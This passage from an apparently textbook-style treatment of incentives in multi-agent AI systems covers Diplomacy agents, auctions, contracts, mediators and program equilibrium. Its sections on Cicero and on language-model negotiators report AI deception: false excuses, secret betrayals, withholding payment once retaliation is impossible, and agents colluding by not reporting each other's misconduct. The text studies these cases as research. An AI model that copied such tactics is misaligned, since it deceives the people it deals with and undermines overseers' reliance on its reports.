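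Refusing contact made deviation much less profitable, but conditional deviators could still gain when few agents at the table refused contact. Sanctioning worked better. When sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, which takes at least four of the seven seats, each deviator won much less often than each sanctioning agent. Fewer sanctioning agents gave weaker protection, so a designer who controls only one or two agents in an open system can't count on this defence, however well those agents apply it.

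### A deviator tuned to the defence

The conditional deviator is an easy opponent for this defence, because it breaks a contract for even a slight advantage and so provokes sanctions early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a "learned deviator" that chooses its moment. It keeps all its contracts until two conditions hold in the same turn:

- The immediate gain from breaking a contract, in chance of winning, is above a threshold $t_\phi$.
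- The others' power to retaliate is below a threshold $t_\psi$.

From then on, it plays as a conditional deviator.

The deviator measures the power to retaliate as either its strongest contract partner's chance of winning or the combined chance of all the remaining opponents, whichever is lower. If the partner has a 5% chance of winning, the measure is at most 5%, because the partner is too weak to do much damage. If the deviator has a 55% chance, its partner 40% and the remaining opponents a combined 5%, the measure is also 5%, because the partner is already the deviator's main rival and would be fighting it anyway.

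The researchers tried a grid of threshold values, playing more than 40,000 games at each setting with one learned deviator against six sanctioning agents. The best settings gave these results:

| | Peace contracts | Full-move contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts honoured | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 | 110 |
| Games with a breach that the deviator won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
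| Advantage in win rate over a sanctioning agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The learned deviator waits to break a contract until there is little time left to punish it, like the agent in the 24-hour queue that over-requested just before midnight. People who play Diplomacy sometimes do the same. The deviator wins more than half of the games in which it breaks a contract, but this win rate doesn't show how much the breach helped, because the deviator picks moments when it is already in a good position.

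By the same conversion as before, an advantage of 1.7% raises a lone deviator's win rate from 14.3% to 14.5%. The gain from deviating fell from more than 10 percentage points to about 0.2, and to about 0.1 with full-move contracts. Over 40,000 games, the standard error of such a win rate is nearly 0.2 points, so the remaining gain is hard to distinguish from zero, and picking the best of many settings tends to exaggerate it. But the search varied only two thresholds, and a more flexible agent might find a better way to cheat. As with any trained deviator, the result is a lower bound on the possible gain.

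### Why the result is only a near-equilibrium

Kramár and colleagues call a population of sanctioning agents a near-equilibrium because the learned deviator has a small advantage, and because an agent can also deviate from the prescribed behaviour by keeping all its contracts but not sanctioning.

An agent that would never sanction does exactly as well as the others while nobody breaks a contract, and better once someone does. In the example above, the sanctioning agent loses 3 points and the deviator 10, and the five other players gain those 13 points without doing anything. Each player would therefore prefer someone else to do the sanctioning. These agents carry nothing over from one game to the next, so a sanctioning agent can't recover its losses in later games. If the agents kept learning, they might gradually stop sanctioning, and they would again gain by breaking contracts. Bachrach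 and Kramár suggest that having the same agents meet over many games, or giving them a reputation system, might prevent this.

The experiments could not show how far such a decline would go, because the networks that suggest and evaluate moves stayed frozen. Those networks had also learned to play without contracts, so agents that learned negotiation and play together might find both better deals and more effective betrayals. The contracts covered two players and one turn, which leaves out three-way alliances and long-term promises. Everyone could see each breach and who had committed it, so there were no false alarms, which would make retaliation less worthwhile. The agents also didn't use natural language, so they couldn't make vague promises or invent excuses.

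### Cicero's silences and excuses

Cicero, which Meta also introduced in 2022, negotiated with people in ordinary English. In an online league it scored more than twice the human average. Its developers tied its messages to its planned moves, so it generally didn't lie about what it was going to do. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero. When Cicero was about to attack someone, every honest message it could send would have hurt its plan, so a filter rejected them all and Cicero stopped writing to that player. In the next round it would often apologise and claim that it had not seen the player's message in time. Many players accepted this and kept working with it, though the excuse became less convincing as Cicero repeated it.

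A test that only compares promises with moves would miss both the silence and the false excuse. Even banning messages doesn't rule out this sort of manipulation. Zijlstra also played against Diplodocus, Meta's agent for Diplomacy without communication. It supported his units in ways that had no tactical use, which he took as an offer to cooperate. When he left himself slightly exposed, it attacked.

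*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Cicero and people broke their word. Cicero and people played 24 games together, and Cicero won 20. It held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 by chance. Software that translated messages into moves found a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people. The rate was 1.2% for people writing to Cicero and 1.5% for people writing to each other. These rates are rough, because only about half of the breaches the software flagged were real.

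The players nevertheless suspected Cicero of lying in 14.4% of its messages, twice the rate for messages from people. They also lied to Cicero more often, labeling about 5% of their own messages to it as lies, compared with 2% of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute this to a belief that Cicero doesn't hold grudges. If they are right, the players were responding to the lack of a sanction, much as the 2022 deviators did.

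### Language models at the negotiating table

More recent experiments have used general-purpose language models without special training for the game. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises in a model's messages, and another checked whether the model's next moves kept them. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%. The other two fell in between.

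These rates aren't comparable to the learned deviator's much lower 0.2 to 0.3%, because nothing in these games made the models sanction a breach, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. All four models broke most of their promises to support another player or join an attack (60% to 78%), but far fewer of their promises to stay neutral (10% to 30%). Duffy and colleagues see this as a sign that the models understand which promises require a sacrifice to keep. But supporting another player also takes more skill than staying away, and the game rejected as invalid 6% to 14% of the orders from the models in their benchmark, so some of the broken promises were probably mistakes. The study also didn't measure whether the models gained by breaking promises, so we can't calculate a deviation gain from it.

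Models differ in style as well as reliability. Every's *would your llm ever lie to you* describes a game in which OpenAI's o3 led a coalition against Germany while secretly protecting it, then turned on the others to win. Claude models kept trying to collaborate even when they needed to deceive someone to survive. These are anecdotes from individual games with 2025 models.

Reinforcement learning might make a model more treacherous if its reward depends only on its own success. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model on Diplomacy, mainly rewarding it for gaining supply centres. They tested whether proposing pacts to players the model planned to attack distinguished late training from early training, and found no statistically significant effect. The test used only short excerpts, which might not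 include both the plan and the promise, so it is weak evidence that training left the model's honesty unchanged. The reward also included a small bonus for each message sent, and the model learned to send duplicates.

The clearest recent measurement of how much agents gain by deceiving comes from a game other than Diplomacy. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had language models and people play a four-player game based on *Risk*, with private, non-binding agreements. People kept 65.4% of their agreements, and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7%. When the researchers prompted agents from a pool of six models to deceive where necessary, the agents' win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%, and the share of agreements they kept fell from 70.6% to 62.2%.

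That gain of about 10 points is close to the lower end of what the conditional deviators achieved in 2022. However, agents prompted to bargain harder, or to ask for more military support, won 30.9% of their games without any instruction to deceive. Much of the gain may have come from playing more assertively rather than from breaking agreements. O'Neill and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for broken deals, such as removing some of the offender's troops, so that keeping a deal would depend less on the other players' willingness to punish.

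## Removing the gain with payments, contracts and mediators

Sanctions kept deviation in Diplomacy unprofitable only while other agents were willing to punish it even though doing so left them worse off. A designer can avoid depending on sanctions by changing the game in advance so that an agent does best by complying even if nobody retaliates. The charge of 3 in the shared queue did this, but it required an operator who could bill both companies, so designers without that power need other tools.

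### Promising payments

Suppose an outsider wants both companies to comply but can't charge anyone, remove an option or rewrite the scheduler. It can only promise payments that depend on what the companies do. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, worked out the least such an outsider must spend to make a chosen behaviour dominant.

In the queue, if the other company complies, a company earns 3 by complying and 5 by over-requesting. If the other over-requests, it earns 0 by complying and 1 by over-requesting. The outsider therefore promises each company 2 for complying if the other complies, and 1.5 for complying if the other over-requests. Complying now earns 5 if the other complies, the same as over-requesting, and 1.5 if the other over-requests, which is more than the 1 from over-requesting. Both companies comply, so the outsider pays 2 to each, or 4 an hour in total,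 and never has to pay the 1.5.

In any finite game where each agent has at least two options, the minimum cost of making a set of strategies $s$ dominant is

$$k(s) = \sum_i g_i(s)$$

This is the sum of the deviation gains, so the exploitability of a prescribed behaviour is also the price of securing it with promised payments. That price may not be worth paying. In the queue, the two companies together gain 4 an hour by moving from mutual over-requesting to mutual compliance, which is exactly what the outsider spends.

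If the behaviour is already an equilibrium, an outsider can secure it by promising payments that never have to be made. In one of Monderer and Tennenholtz's examples, two agents choose between a fast service provider, which gives a lone user 6, and a slow one, which gives a lone user 4. Sharing either provider halves the payoff. The outsider promises 10 to agent 1 if both choose the fast provider, and 10 to agent 2 if both choose the slow one. The fast provider is then best for agent 1 whatever agent 2 does, and the slow one is best for agent 2 whatever agent 1 does. They choose different providers, so the outsider pays nothing. The same method would work for the choice between data formats, where promising 3.5 to any agent that uses the new format alone makes the new format dominant.

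The outsider must be able to see what each agent did, and the agents must believe that the outsider will pay. The outsider must have the money even for a payment it expects never to make, because the agents could cooperate to collect it. If both agents in the example chose the fast provider, they would get 16 in total, including the outsider's payment of 10, compared with 10 in total if they chose different providers. Agent 1 could share the payment with agent 2 and leave both better off. In the queue, a reward for each complying agent also gives companies a reason to register more agents.

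### Making honest reports pay

Sometimes the designer needs information that only the agents have, such as how much a machine is worth to each company. Payments can make it best for the agents to report this truthfully, as when the winner of the hourly auction paid the other company's bid. With more bidders, the winner of such a second-price auction pays the second-highest bid. If three companies value a machine at 40, 65 and 90 and bid truthfully, the company that values it at 90 pays 65 and gains 25. The company that values it at 65 could win only by bidding more than 90, and would then pay 90 and lose 25.

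The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends this rule to many items. It picks the allocation with the highest total reported value, then charges each participant the loss its presence causes the others. Suppose an operator has two identical machines. Company A values the pair at 10 but has no use for just one. B and C each want one machine, which B values at 7 and C at 6. The best allocation gives B and C one machine each, for a total value of 13.

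| Company | Others' best total without it | Others' total with it | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 10 | 7 | 3 |

B gains 7 − 4 = 3. It can't reduce its payment by bidding less, because the payment depends only on the other companies' bids. If it bids below 4, A gets both machines and B gets nothing.

The revelation principle lets designers limit their search to truthful mechanisms. For any result that agents reach at an equilibrium of one mechanism, there is another mechanism with an equilibrium where they report truthfully and reach the same result. In the earlier auction where the winner paid its own bid, both companies bid half their value. The operator could instead ask the companies for their values and bid half of each value on their behalf. If a company with a value of 8 reports 8, the operator bids 4 for it, as the company would have done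 itself, so it has no reason to lie. But the new mechanism may also have untruthful equilibria, and the companies have to trust the operator with their exact values.

Much less is possible without payments. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if there are at least three possible outcomes and agents may rank them in any order, truthful voting is a dominant strategy for every agent only when a single agent decides the outcome.

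Even with payments, VCG has several weaknesses, including vulnerability to collusion. Suppose B and C value a machine at only 2 each, but agree to bid 10 each. They win, and each pays nothing, because the other's bid alone matches A's 10. Instead of going to A, the machines go to companies that value them at 4 in total. A single company could do the same by registering two agents.

VCG can also run a deficit. If a seller values a machine at 4 and a buyer values it at 10, VCG charges the buyer 4, the value the seller gives up, and pays the seller 10, the value the buyer gains. Someone else has to provide the missing 6. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when the buyer's and seller's possible values overlap, no rule for such sales can be efficient, self-financing and voluntary while also giving both sides a reason to report their values honestly.

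Computation is also a problem. With 30 different machines, a company could have a different value for each of more than a billion packages, and finding the best allocation is NP-hard. A shortcut can make lying profitable. Suppose the operator accepts the highest bids first but keeps the VCG payment rule. In the example with two machines, A's bid of 10 for the pair beats B's truthful bid of 7. If B instead bids 11, B gets one machine and C gets the other. B then pays 10 − 6 = 4 for a machine it values at 7, so it gains 3 by lying.

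All of these rules also need an honest auctioneer that can collect payments and keep bids secret. An auctioneer who sees the winning bid of 90 could invent a bid of 89 and raise the price from 65 to 89. If the participants compute the result themselves, the designer has to ensure that none of them gains by deviating from the prescribed computation, as in the network protocols of Shneidman and Parkes.

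### Language models in an auction

A truthful mechanism makes honesty an agent's best strategy, but the agent may not follow it. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested this with two of Meta's open language models, Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Llama 4 Scout. Agents running the same model negotiated or bid against each other, usually in 30 trials per condition. In some conditions, the agents had to use a fixed message format based on A2A, a protocol that lets different organisations' agents delegate tasks to one another. A checking program could also reject messages that broke the negotiation's rules.

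In a second-price auction with values of 40, 65 and 90, the agent with the highest value won every time with both models. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was 90 in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1's was 90 only once and otherwise varied between 75 and 100. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that whether the truthfulness guarantee holds in practice depends on the model.

The reported numbers support the narrower conclusion that the mechanism removed the gain from lying. Every winning bid was above 65, so the winner paid 65 whether or not it bid truthfully, and Llama 3.1 neither gained nor lost by misreporting. Inaccurate bids would matter if the values were closer together. If the second company valued the item at 80 and bid truthfully, a company that valued it at 90 but bid 75 would lose the item and a profit of 10, and the item would go to the company that valued it less.

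In another test, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. Each agent valued a different good at 2 per unit and the other at 1, so the best division was worth 400 in total and an equal split 300. When the agents negotiated freely, their agreements averaged 75% to 76% of the best total, about the same as an equal split. A fixed format for offers raised this to 84% with Llama 4 Scout but had almost no effect with Llama 3.1. The checking program had little effect on the average, but it nearly halved the standard deviation of Llama 3.1's results, from 0.152 to 0.083. Albayaydh and Zhao also report less variation for Llama 4 Scout, but a change from 0.066 to 0.058 could easily be chance in 30 trials.

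A third task, in which three agents had to divide five jobs, failed. Only one of 24 trials ended in agreement before the researchers ran out of API quota, and a gap in the code gave all the planned conditions the same instructions. Errors in reading the models' answers also distorted the first results of the other two tests, but the researchers found these errors and reran the trials. The study is therefore weak evidence about language models in general, especially as both models were well behind the best available in 2026.

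### Contracts between the agents

If two agents can make binding agreements about money, they may not need an outsider. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent can propose a contract that transfers payoff from one agent to another under specified conditions. The contract takes effect only if every agent accepts it. The agents may still act as they like afterwards, but the transfers happen automatically.

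In the queue, company A could propose that a company that over-requests while the other complies must pay the other 2.5. The payoffs under the contract are:

| | B complies | B over-requests |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| A over-requests | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Complying is now each company's dominant strategy. Both companies have a reason to sign, because each would get 1 without the contract and 3 with it. No money comes from outside, and none changes hands as long as both comply.

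Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if all agents can see the state of the game, one agent proposes the contract, and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, then every subgame perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total payoff, which repetition alone does not guarantee.

But the proposer keeps the whole benefit. B gets 1 if it rejects the contract, so A can add a signing fee of 2, which leaves A with 5 and B with 1. Letting several agents make proposals does not solve this, because the proof no longer holds and some equilibria may be inefficient. A designer can cap the transfers to make the division fairer, but the cap may exclude some of the best contracts.

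The tests used groups of two, four and eight agents trained by reinforcement learning. In a game called Cleanup, agents earn rewards by eating apples, which grow only if someone removes waste from a river. Agents trained separately didn't clean because cleaning earned them nothing. A contract could require the other agents to jointly pay an agent for each piece of waste it removed. Allowing agents to give each other rewards without a contract hardly helped, because no agent had a reason to give any.

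Ordinary training with contracts worked in simple games but did worse in harder ones, probably because agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to play under them. A two-stage method did better by first training the agents to play under randomly chosen contracts, then freezing how they played and training them to propose and accept contracts. In the harder games, this method almost always matched or beat a single program that controlled all the agents. The exception was a two-agent harvesting game where the agents barely interfered with each other, so a contract could improve little. For each game, the researchers chose the form of the contract by hand and left the agents to set only the amount, which a designer can't do without knowing which behaviour causes the problem.

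The contracts also needed someone who could detect the relevant action. When nobody can see how hard an agent works, a contract can pay for results instead. *An overview of incentive contracting* (Kraus, 1996) studies a manager agent that hands a task to a contractor agent and can't watch it closely. Suppose that careful work costs the contractor 2 and succeeds 90% of the time, while careless work costs nothing and succeeds 40% of the time. A reward $R$ for success makes careful work worthwhile if $0.9R - 2 \ge 0.4R$, so $R$ must be at least 4. With the smallest such reward, the manager pays 3.6 on average, but it could pay just 2 if it could observe the effort.

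### Contracts written by language models

Language models can write their own contract terms. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cross a board of red and blue squares. Each agent needed a chip of the right colour for every square but started with chips of only one colour, so it often had to rely on the other agent to provide chips for some of its moves. Without contracts, agents broke 32% of their promises to provide chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the small model Qwen-3-30B.

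When a program enforced the agreed terms, the agents' average joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each agent needed the other's help, both reached the goal 79% of the time, compared with 61% without a contract. With contracts in ordinary language, which another model interpreted and enforced at each move, both reached it only 46% of the time. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to reach the goal. But agents with ordinary-language contracts more often assumed that the contract was enough and turned down the extra trades they needed. Even an enforced contract can therefore leave agents worse off than no contract if they misunderstand it.

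*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) measured how often models break a contract that nothing enforces. Three newer models played a caterer or its customer over 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. They were told to maximise their own payoff, and their partner was a program that kept the contract unless the model broke it. The models broke it in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate. As the customer, it typically withheld the final payment after receiving all the goods, when the caterer could no longer respond. Its average payoff was 366, compared with 344 for a customer that kept the contract, so it gained at least 22, or about 6%, by deviating.

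Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not reduce the breaches. Telling the models not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the partner again, cut the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Such an instruction helps only if each agent's owner includes it, and the owners would earn less by doing so.

### Mediators

A mediator is a trusted program that plays on behalf of any agent that asks it to. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) proposed mediators as a way to make behaviour stable against deviations by groups as well as individuals. Agents remain free to play for themselves, but an agent that delegates can't then override the mediator's choice of action.

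In the queue, the mediator publishes a simple rule. If both companies delegate, it complies for both. If only one delegates, it over-requests for that company. This adds a third option to the game:

| | B delegates | B complies | B over-requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A delegates | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| A complies | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A over-requests | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B delegates, A gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for itself. If B does anything else, delegating is still at least as good for A as any alternative. When both companies delegate, each gets 3 without any payments. No joint switch makes both better off, so the queue now has a strong equilibrium, which it lacked before. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023), a paper on related protections, reports that several classes of mediator guarantee such equilibria. However, both companies over-requesting is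 still an equilibrium, because a company gains nothing by being the only one to delegate.

Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Routing Mediators*, applied the idea to traffic in networks. On the wide and narrow roads from Pigou's example, a navigation service could send half of its users, chosen at random, down each road, for an average trip of 45 minutes. If any driver refuses to delegate, the service sends all its users down the narrow road, and everyone's trip then takes an hour. A driver who refuses therefore loses 15 minutes on average.

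This works only if the service controls the cars. Otherwise, a driver could sign up and then ignore an instruction to take the slower road. The threat is also fragile, because one broken navigation unit would delay every driver by 15 minutes on average. The service could ignore a few refusals, but then a few drivers could refuse and use the fast road.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared mediators with contracts, repeated play and reputation systems. Six language models played four games in which individual and collective interests conflict. For mediators and contracts, each agent proposed one, the agents voted, and each could then decide whether to use the winner. The researchers scaled the payoffs so that 0% means that everyone defects and 100% means that everyone cooperates:

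| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Single game, nothing added | 7% |
| Reputation, with a longer record of past dealings | 23% |
| Reputation, with partners' own past moves only | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

In theory, full cooperation can be an equilibrium under every arrangement except the single game, so the differences among the other arrangements come from how the models behaved. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator even when this was the best choice, which explains most of the gap between mediators and contracts. When the researchers simulated users switching to whichever models earned more, payoffs rose to at least 99% under mediators, contracts and repeated play. This competition strengthened cooperation in those games but eliminated the little there was in the single game. The experiment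 did not test enforcement, however, because the software always applied the winning contract and ran the winning mediator exactly as written.

### Programs that read each other's code

Two agents do not need the mediator if each can read the other's program before acting. Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004 and called it program equilibrium. Each company in the queue submits a program that receives the other's source code as input and then chooses an action. Suppose both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, comply. Otherwise, over-request." Both comply and get 3. If one company submits a different program, the other company's program over-requests, and the company that deviated gets at most 1.

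The equilibrium depends on the programs' source code matching exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that two such programs will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. An extra space would have the same effect.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaced the comparison with a proof. Its programs comply if they can prove that the other program will comply with them. Each program needs a proof about the other, and Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that this circular condition can be met. The theorem states that if a proof system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "both programs comply". If there is a proof of P, both programs will find it and comply, which makes P true. The proof system can prove this from the code, so by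 Löb's theorem it can prove P, and both programs comply. A program that always over-requests gains nothing from this, because a sound proof system can't prove that it will comply.

Real programs can't search for proofs forever, so the 2016 paper proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that only search proofs up to a certain length. These programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since checked results of this kind in the proof assistant Lean (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026).

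Simulation is an alternative to proof. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) analyses programs that comply outright with a small probability ε and otherwise run the other program and copy what it does. If both companies use such a program with ε at 0.1, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after ten programs on average, with one that complies and is copied by the rest. Against such a program, a company that always over-requests would average 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 instead of 3. In the queue, ε can be as high as one third. Above that, an agent gains by over-requesting occasionally. The method is harder with three agents because each program must simulate two others. With ε at 0.1, every run starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the number can grow without end.

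All these programs need proof that the code they read is the code that will run. They must also be able to work out how that code will behave, which can't be proved for most language models. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses a language model to read the other agent's program and predict what it will do. This removes the need to prove how the program will behave, but also the guarantee a proof would give, since a company could write code that the language model misjudges.

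When agents can read each other's code, bad outcomes can be equilibria as well as good ones. There is a folk theorem for program equilibria, so one company could submit a program that accepts only an unequal deal. Transparency can also help agents collude against the people who run the system. Duclaux and colleagues consider agents that are supposed to report each other's misconduct but cooperate with each other by not reporting it. In their simulations, the more the agents could learn about each other's programs, the more they cooperated. A designer who wants two agents to check each other may therefore want to keep them from reading each other's code.

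### Matching the tool to the system

| Tool | Money | What someone must verify | Whom the agents must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised payments | From outside; 4 an hour in the queue | Each agent's action | The payer |
| Second-price auction and VCG | From winners, sometimes with a deficit | Who bid and who paid | The auctioneer |
| Contracts | Between the agents | The actions or results in the contract | An enforcer |
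| Mediator | None | Who delegated | The mediator |
| Program equilibrium | None | That the published code is what runs | Whoever certifies the code |

The queue's operator can already see requests and bill companies, so a charge is its simplest choice. If it could see requests but not bill anyone, it could offer to act as a mediator, since it controls the scheduler. Two companies with no operator to rely on could sign a contract if a court or a payment service would enforce it. Program equilibrium is better suited to small programs with fixed code, such as automated trading rules on a blockchain, than to agents built on language models.

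Any of these tools has to apply to companies, not just to their agents. Otherwise, a company could delegate one agent to the mediator, or publish the code of one well-behaved program, while a second agent under another name requests too much.

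## Checking agents that learn

The deviation gain is calculated with the other agents' behaviour held fixed. But an agent that keeps learning reacts to what others do, and a deviator can plan for that reaction. The agent's learning rule does stay fixed, so the designer has to prescribe and check that rule.

### Learning rules as strategies

A learning rule determines an agent's next choice from everything the agent has seen so far. The rule is therefore a strategy for the repeated game, and the agent's owner can deviate by installing a different rule.

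The owner can also keep the prescribed rule but give it false information. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study people whose learning agents play a game repeatedly on their behalf. Each user tells their own agent what they want, and users can generally gain by misstating it. In a companion paper on auctions, they found that this happens even in second-price auctions, where people who bid for themselves do best by bidding truthfully. Every losing bid earns nothing, so a losing agent never learns to bid its true value. The winner's price then depends on how both agents learned, which the users can influence. In first-price auctions, users did best to tell their agents the truth.

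### Efficient learning equilibrium

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, treated the choice of a learning rule as a move in a game between designers. Researchers had mostly asked whether agents reach an equilibrium if they all use the same rule. Designers at different companies have no reason to pick the same one, so Brafman and Tennenholtz required the rules themselves to be in equilibrium. Let $U_1(G, \pi, \rho)$ be agent 1's long-run average payoff in game $G$ when the agents use rules π and ρ. The rules form a learning equilibrium if

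$$U_1(G, \pi', \rho) \le U_1(G, \pi, \rho) \quad \text{for every rule } \pi' \text{ and every game } G$$

and the same holds for agent 2. The agents don't know at the start which game they are in, so the condition has to hold for every game in the class. An efficient learning equilibrium must also work quickly:

- If both agents keep to their rules, each soon averages nearly as much as in a Nash equilibrium of the game, as if they had known the game from the outset.
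- If one agent switches rules at any point, it soon averages at most ε more than it would have without switching.

"Soon" means within a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of options and the required precision. Without this condition, a deviation might stay profitable for longer than the system runs.

Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that such rules exist for two agents who can see each other's actions and payoffs. With $k$ options each, the agents first play all $k^2$ combinations, which takes four rounds in the queue. They then know the payoff table, compute a Nash equilibrium by a shared procedure, and play it. If one agent deviates, the other ignores its own payoff and tries to minimise the deviator's.

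The punisher may not yet know which actions hurt the deviator, so it assumes that every untried combination gives the deviator zero. It plays the mix of actions that would be most damaging if that were true, and corrects its table whenever a new combination comes up. Until one does, the deviator averages no more than a fully informed punisher would allow. New combinations can come up at most $k^2$ times, so the deviator can gain from the punisher's ignorance only for a limited time. But with the queue's payoffs and ε at 0.1, the proof's bound on that time is more than $10^{22}$ rounds, even though the punisher has only four combinations to discover.

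In the queue, these rules lead both agents to over-request, because that is the only Nash equilibrium. Under a second version, the agents maximize their total payoff and can pay each other, so that each does at least as well as it could guarantee on its own. The queue's agents then comply after the first four rounds, and they need no payments because they benefit equally.

The construction fails if agents can't see each other's payoffs. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the row agent's payoff, which is the same in two possible games. The column agent's payoff depends on the game:

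| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 6; 0 in game 1, 9 in game 2 | 0; 100 in game 1, 1 in game 2 |
| Down | 5; −100 in game 1, 11 in game 2 | 1; 500 in game 1, 10 in game 2 |

The only equilibrium is Down and Right in game 1, and Up and Left in game 2. But in game 2, the column agent can behave as it would in game 1. The row agent can't tell the difference, so it ends up playing Down. The column agent then gets 10 instead of 9, and the row agent gets 1 instead of 6. No pair of rules can prevent this and still perform well in both games. Companies that share a queue are usually in this position, because they can see each other's requests but not what the jobs are worth. Agents that always receive identical payoffs need less information. They can play at random until they have tried everything, then repeat whatever gave the highest payoff.

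*Robust Learning Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2012) strengthens learning equilibrium for auctions by requiring that the learning rules recover after agents have failed to follow them for a while. This resembles the step from Nash to subgame perfect equilibrium.

### A dispute about what equilibrium is for

In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) objected that researchers kept proving that learning rules converge to an equilibrium without explaining why that mattered. They identified five aims that this work mixed together: computing equilibria, describing how people learn, finding learning rules that are in equilibrium with each other, controlling teams, and earning high payoffs against a given class of opponents. They considered the third aim legitimate but knew of only one example, Brafman and Tennenholtz's work. They also doubted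 that equilibrium is much of a guide in complex games, noting that the winners of rock-paper-scissors championships never play the equilibrium strategy.

Several researchers replied in the same journal. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, wrote that economists want to know when play will come to resemble an equilibrium, and that assuming the learning rules start in one presupposes what they want to explain. They also rejected the championship example because someone always wins a tournament, and the relevant test is whether any strategy would do better on average against the whole field. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2007), in *Learning equilibrium as a generalization of learning to optimize*, defended learning equilibrium as the natural extension of single-agent learning to many agents.

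Fudenberg and Levine's objection matters less to a designer than to an economist, because a designer can ship every agent with the prescribed rule and then needs to know only whether an owner would gain by replacing it. The objection matters again in open systems, where owners choose their rules separately and nobody starts them in equilibrium.

In simulated robot soccer, 22 players each make a decision ten times a second with incomplete information. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, saw little hope of identifying any equilibrium in such a game. Designers of systems that large have to rely on agents trained to find profitable deviations.

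### What low regret guarantees

Many learning rules aim for low regret instead of equilibrium. An agent's regret for an option $a$ is how much more it would have earned by choosing $a$ in every round, given the moves the others actually made:

$$R_i(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ u_i(a, a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a_i^t, a_{-i}^t) \right]$$

A rule has low regret, or "no regret", if the largest of these sums, divided by the number of rounds $T$, shrinks to zero or below as $T$ grows, no matter what the other agents do.

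*The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* (Young, 2016) describes a simple rule of this kind called regret matching. The agent makes its first choice at random. After each round it updates its regret for every option, then chooses among those with positive regret in proportion to their regrets. If no option has positive regret, it chooses at random.

Suppose that both companies' agents use regret matching in the queue with a charge of 1.5. Each gets 3 if both comply and −0.5 if both over-request. A lone over-requester gets 3.5 and its partner 0. One possible run begins like this:

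| Round | A's choice | B's choice | Payoffs (A, B) | A's regrets (comply, over-request) | B's regrets (comply, over-request) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comply | Comply | 3, 3 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| 2 | Over-request | Over-request | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3 | Comply | Over-request | 0, 3.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| 4 | Comply | Over-request | 0, 3.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |

In round 1, each agent would have earned 0.5 more by over-requesting, so both over-request in round 2. Each then earns 0.5 less than it would have by complying, which makes its regrets for the two actions equal, so both agents choose at random in round 3. From then on, A has positive regret only for complying and B only for over-requesting, so they repeat those choices forever. They have reached a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, and the random choices in round 3 determined which company gets 0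 an hour.

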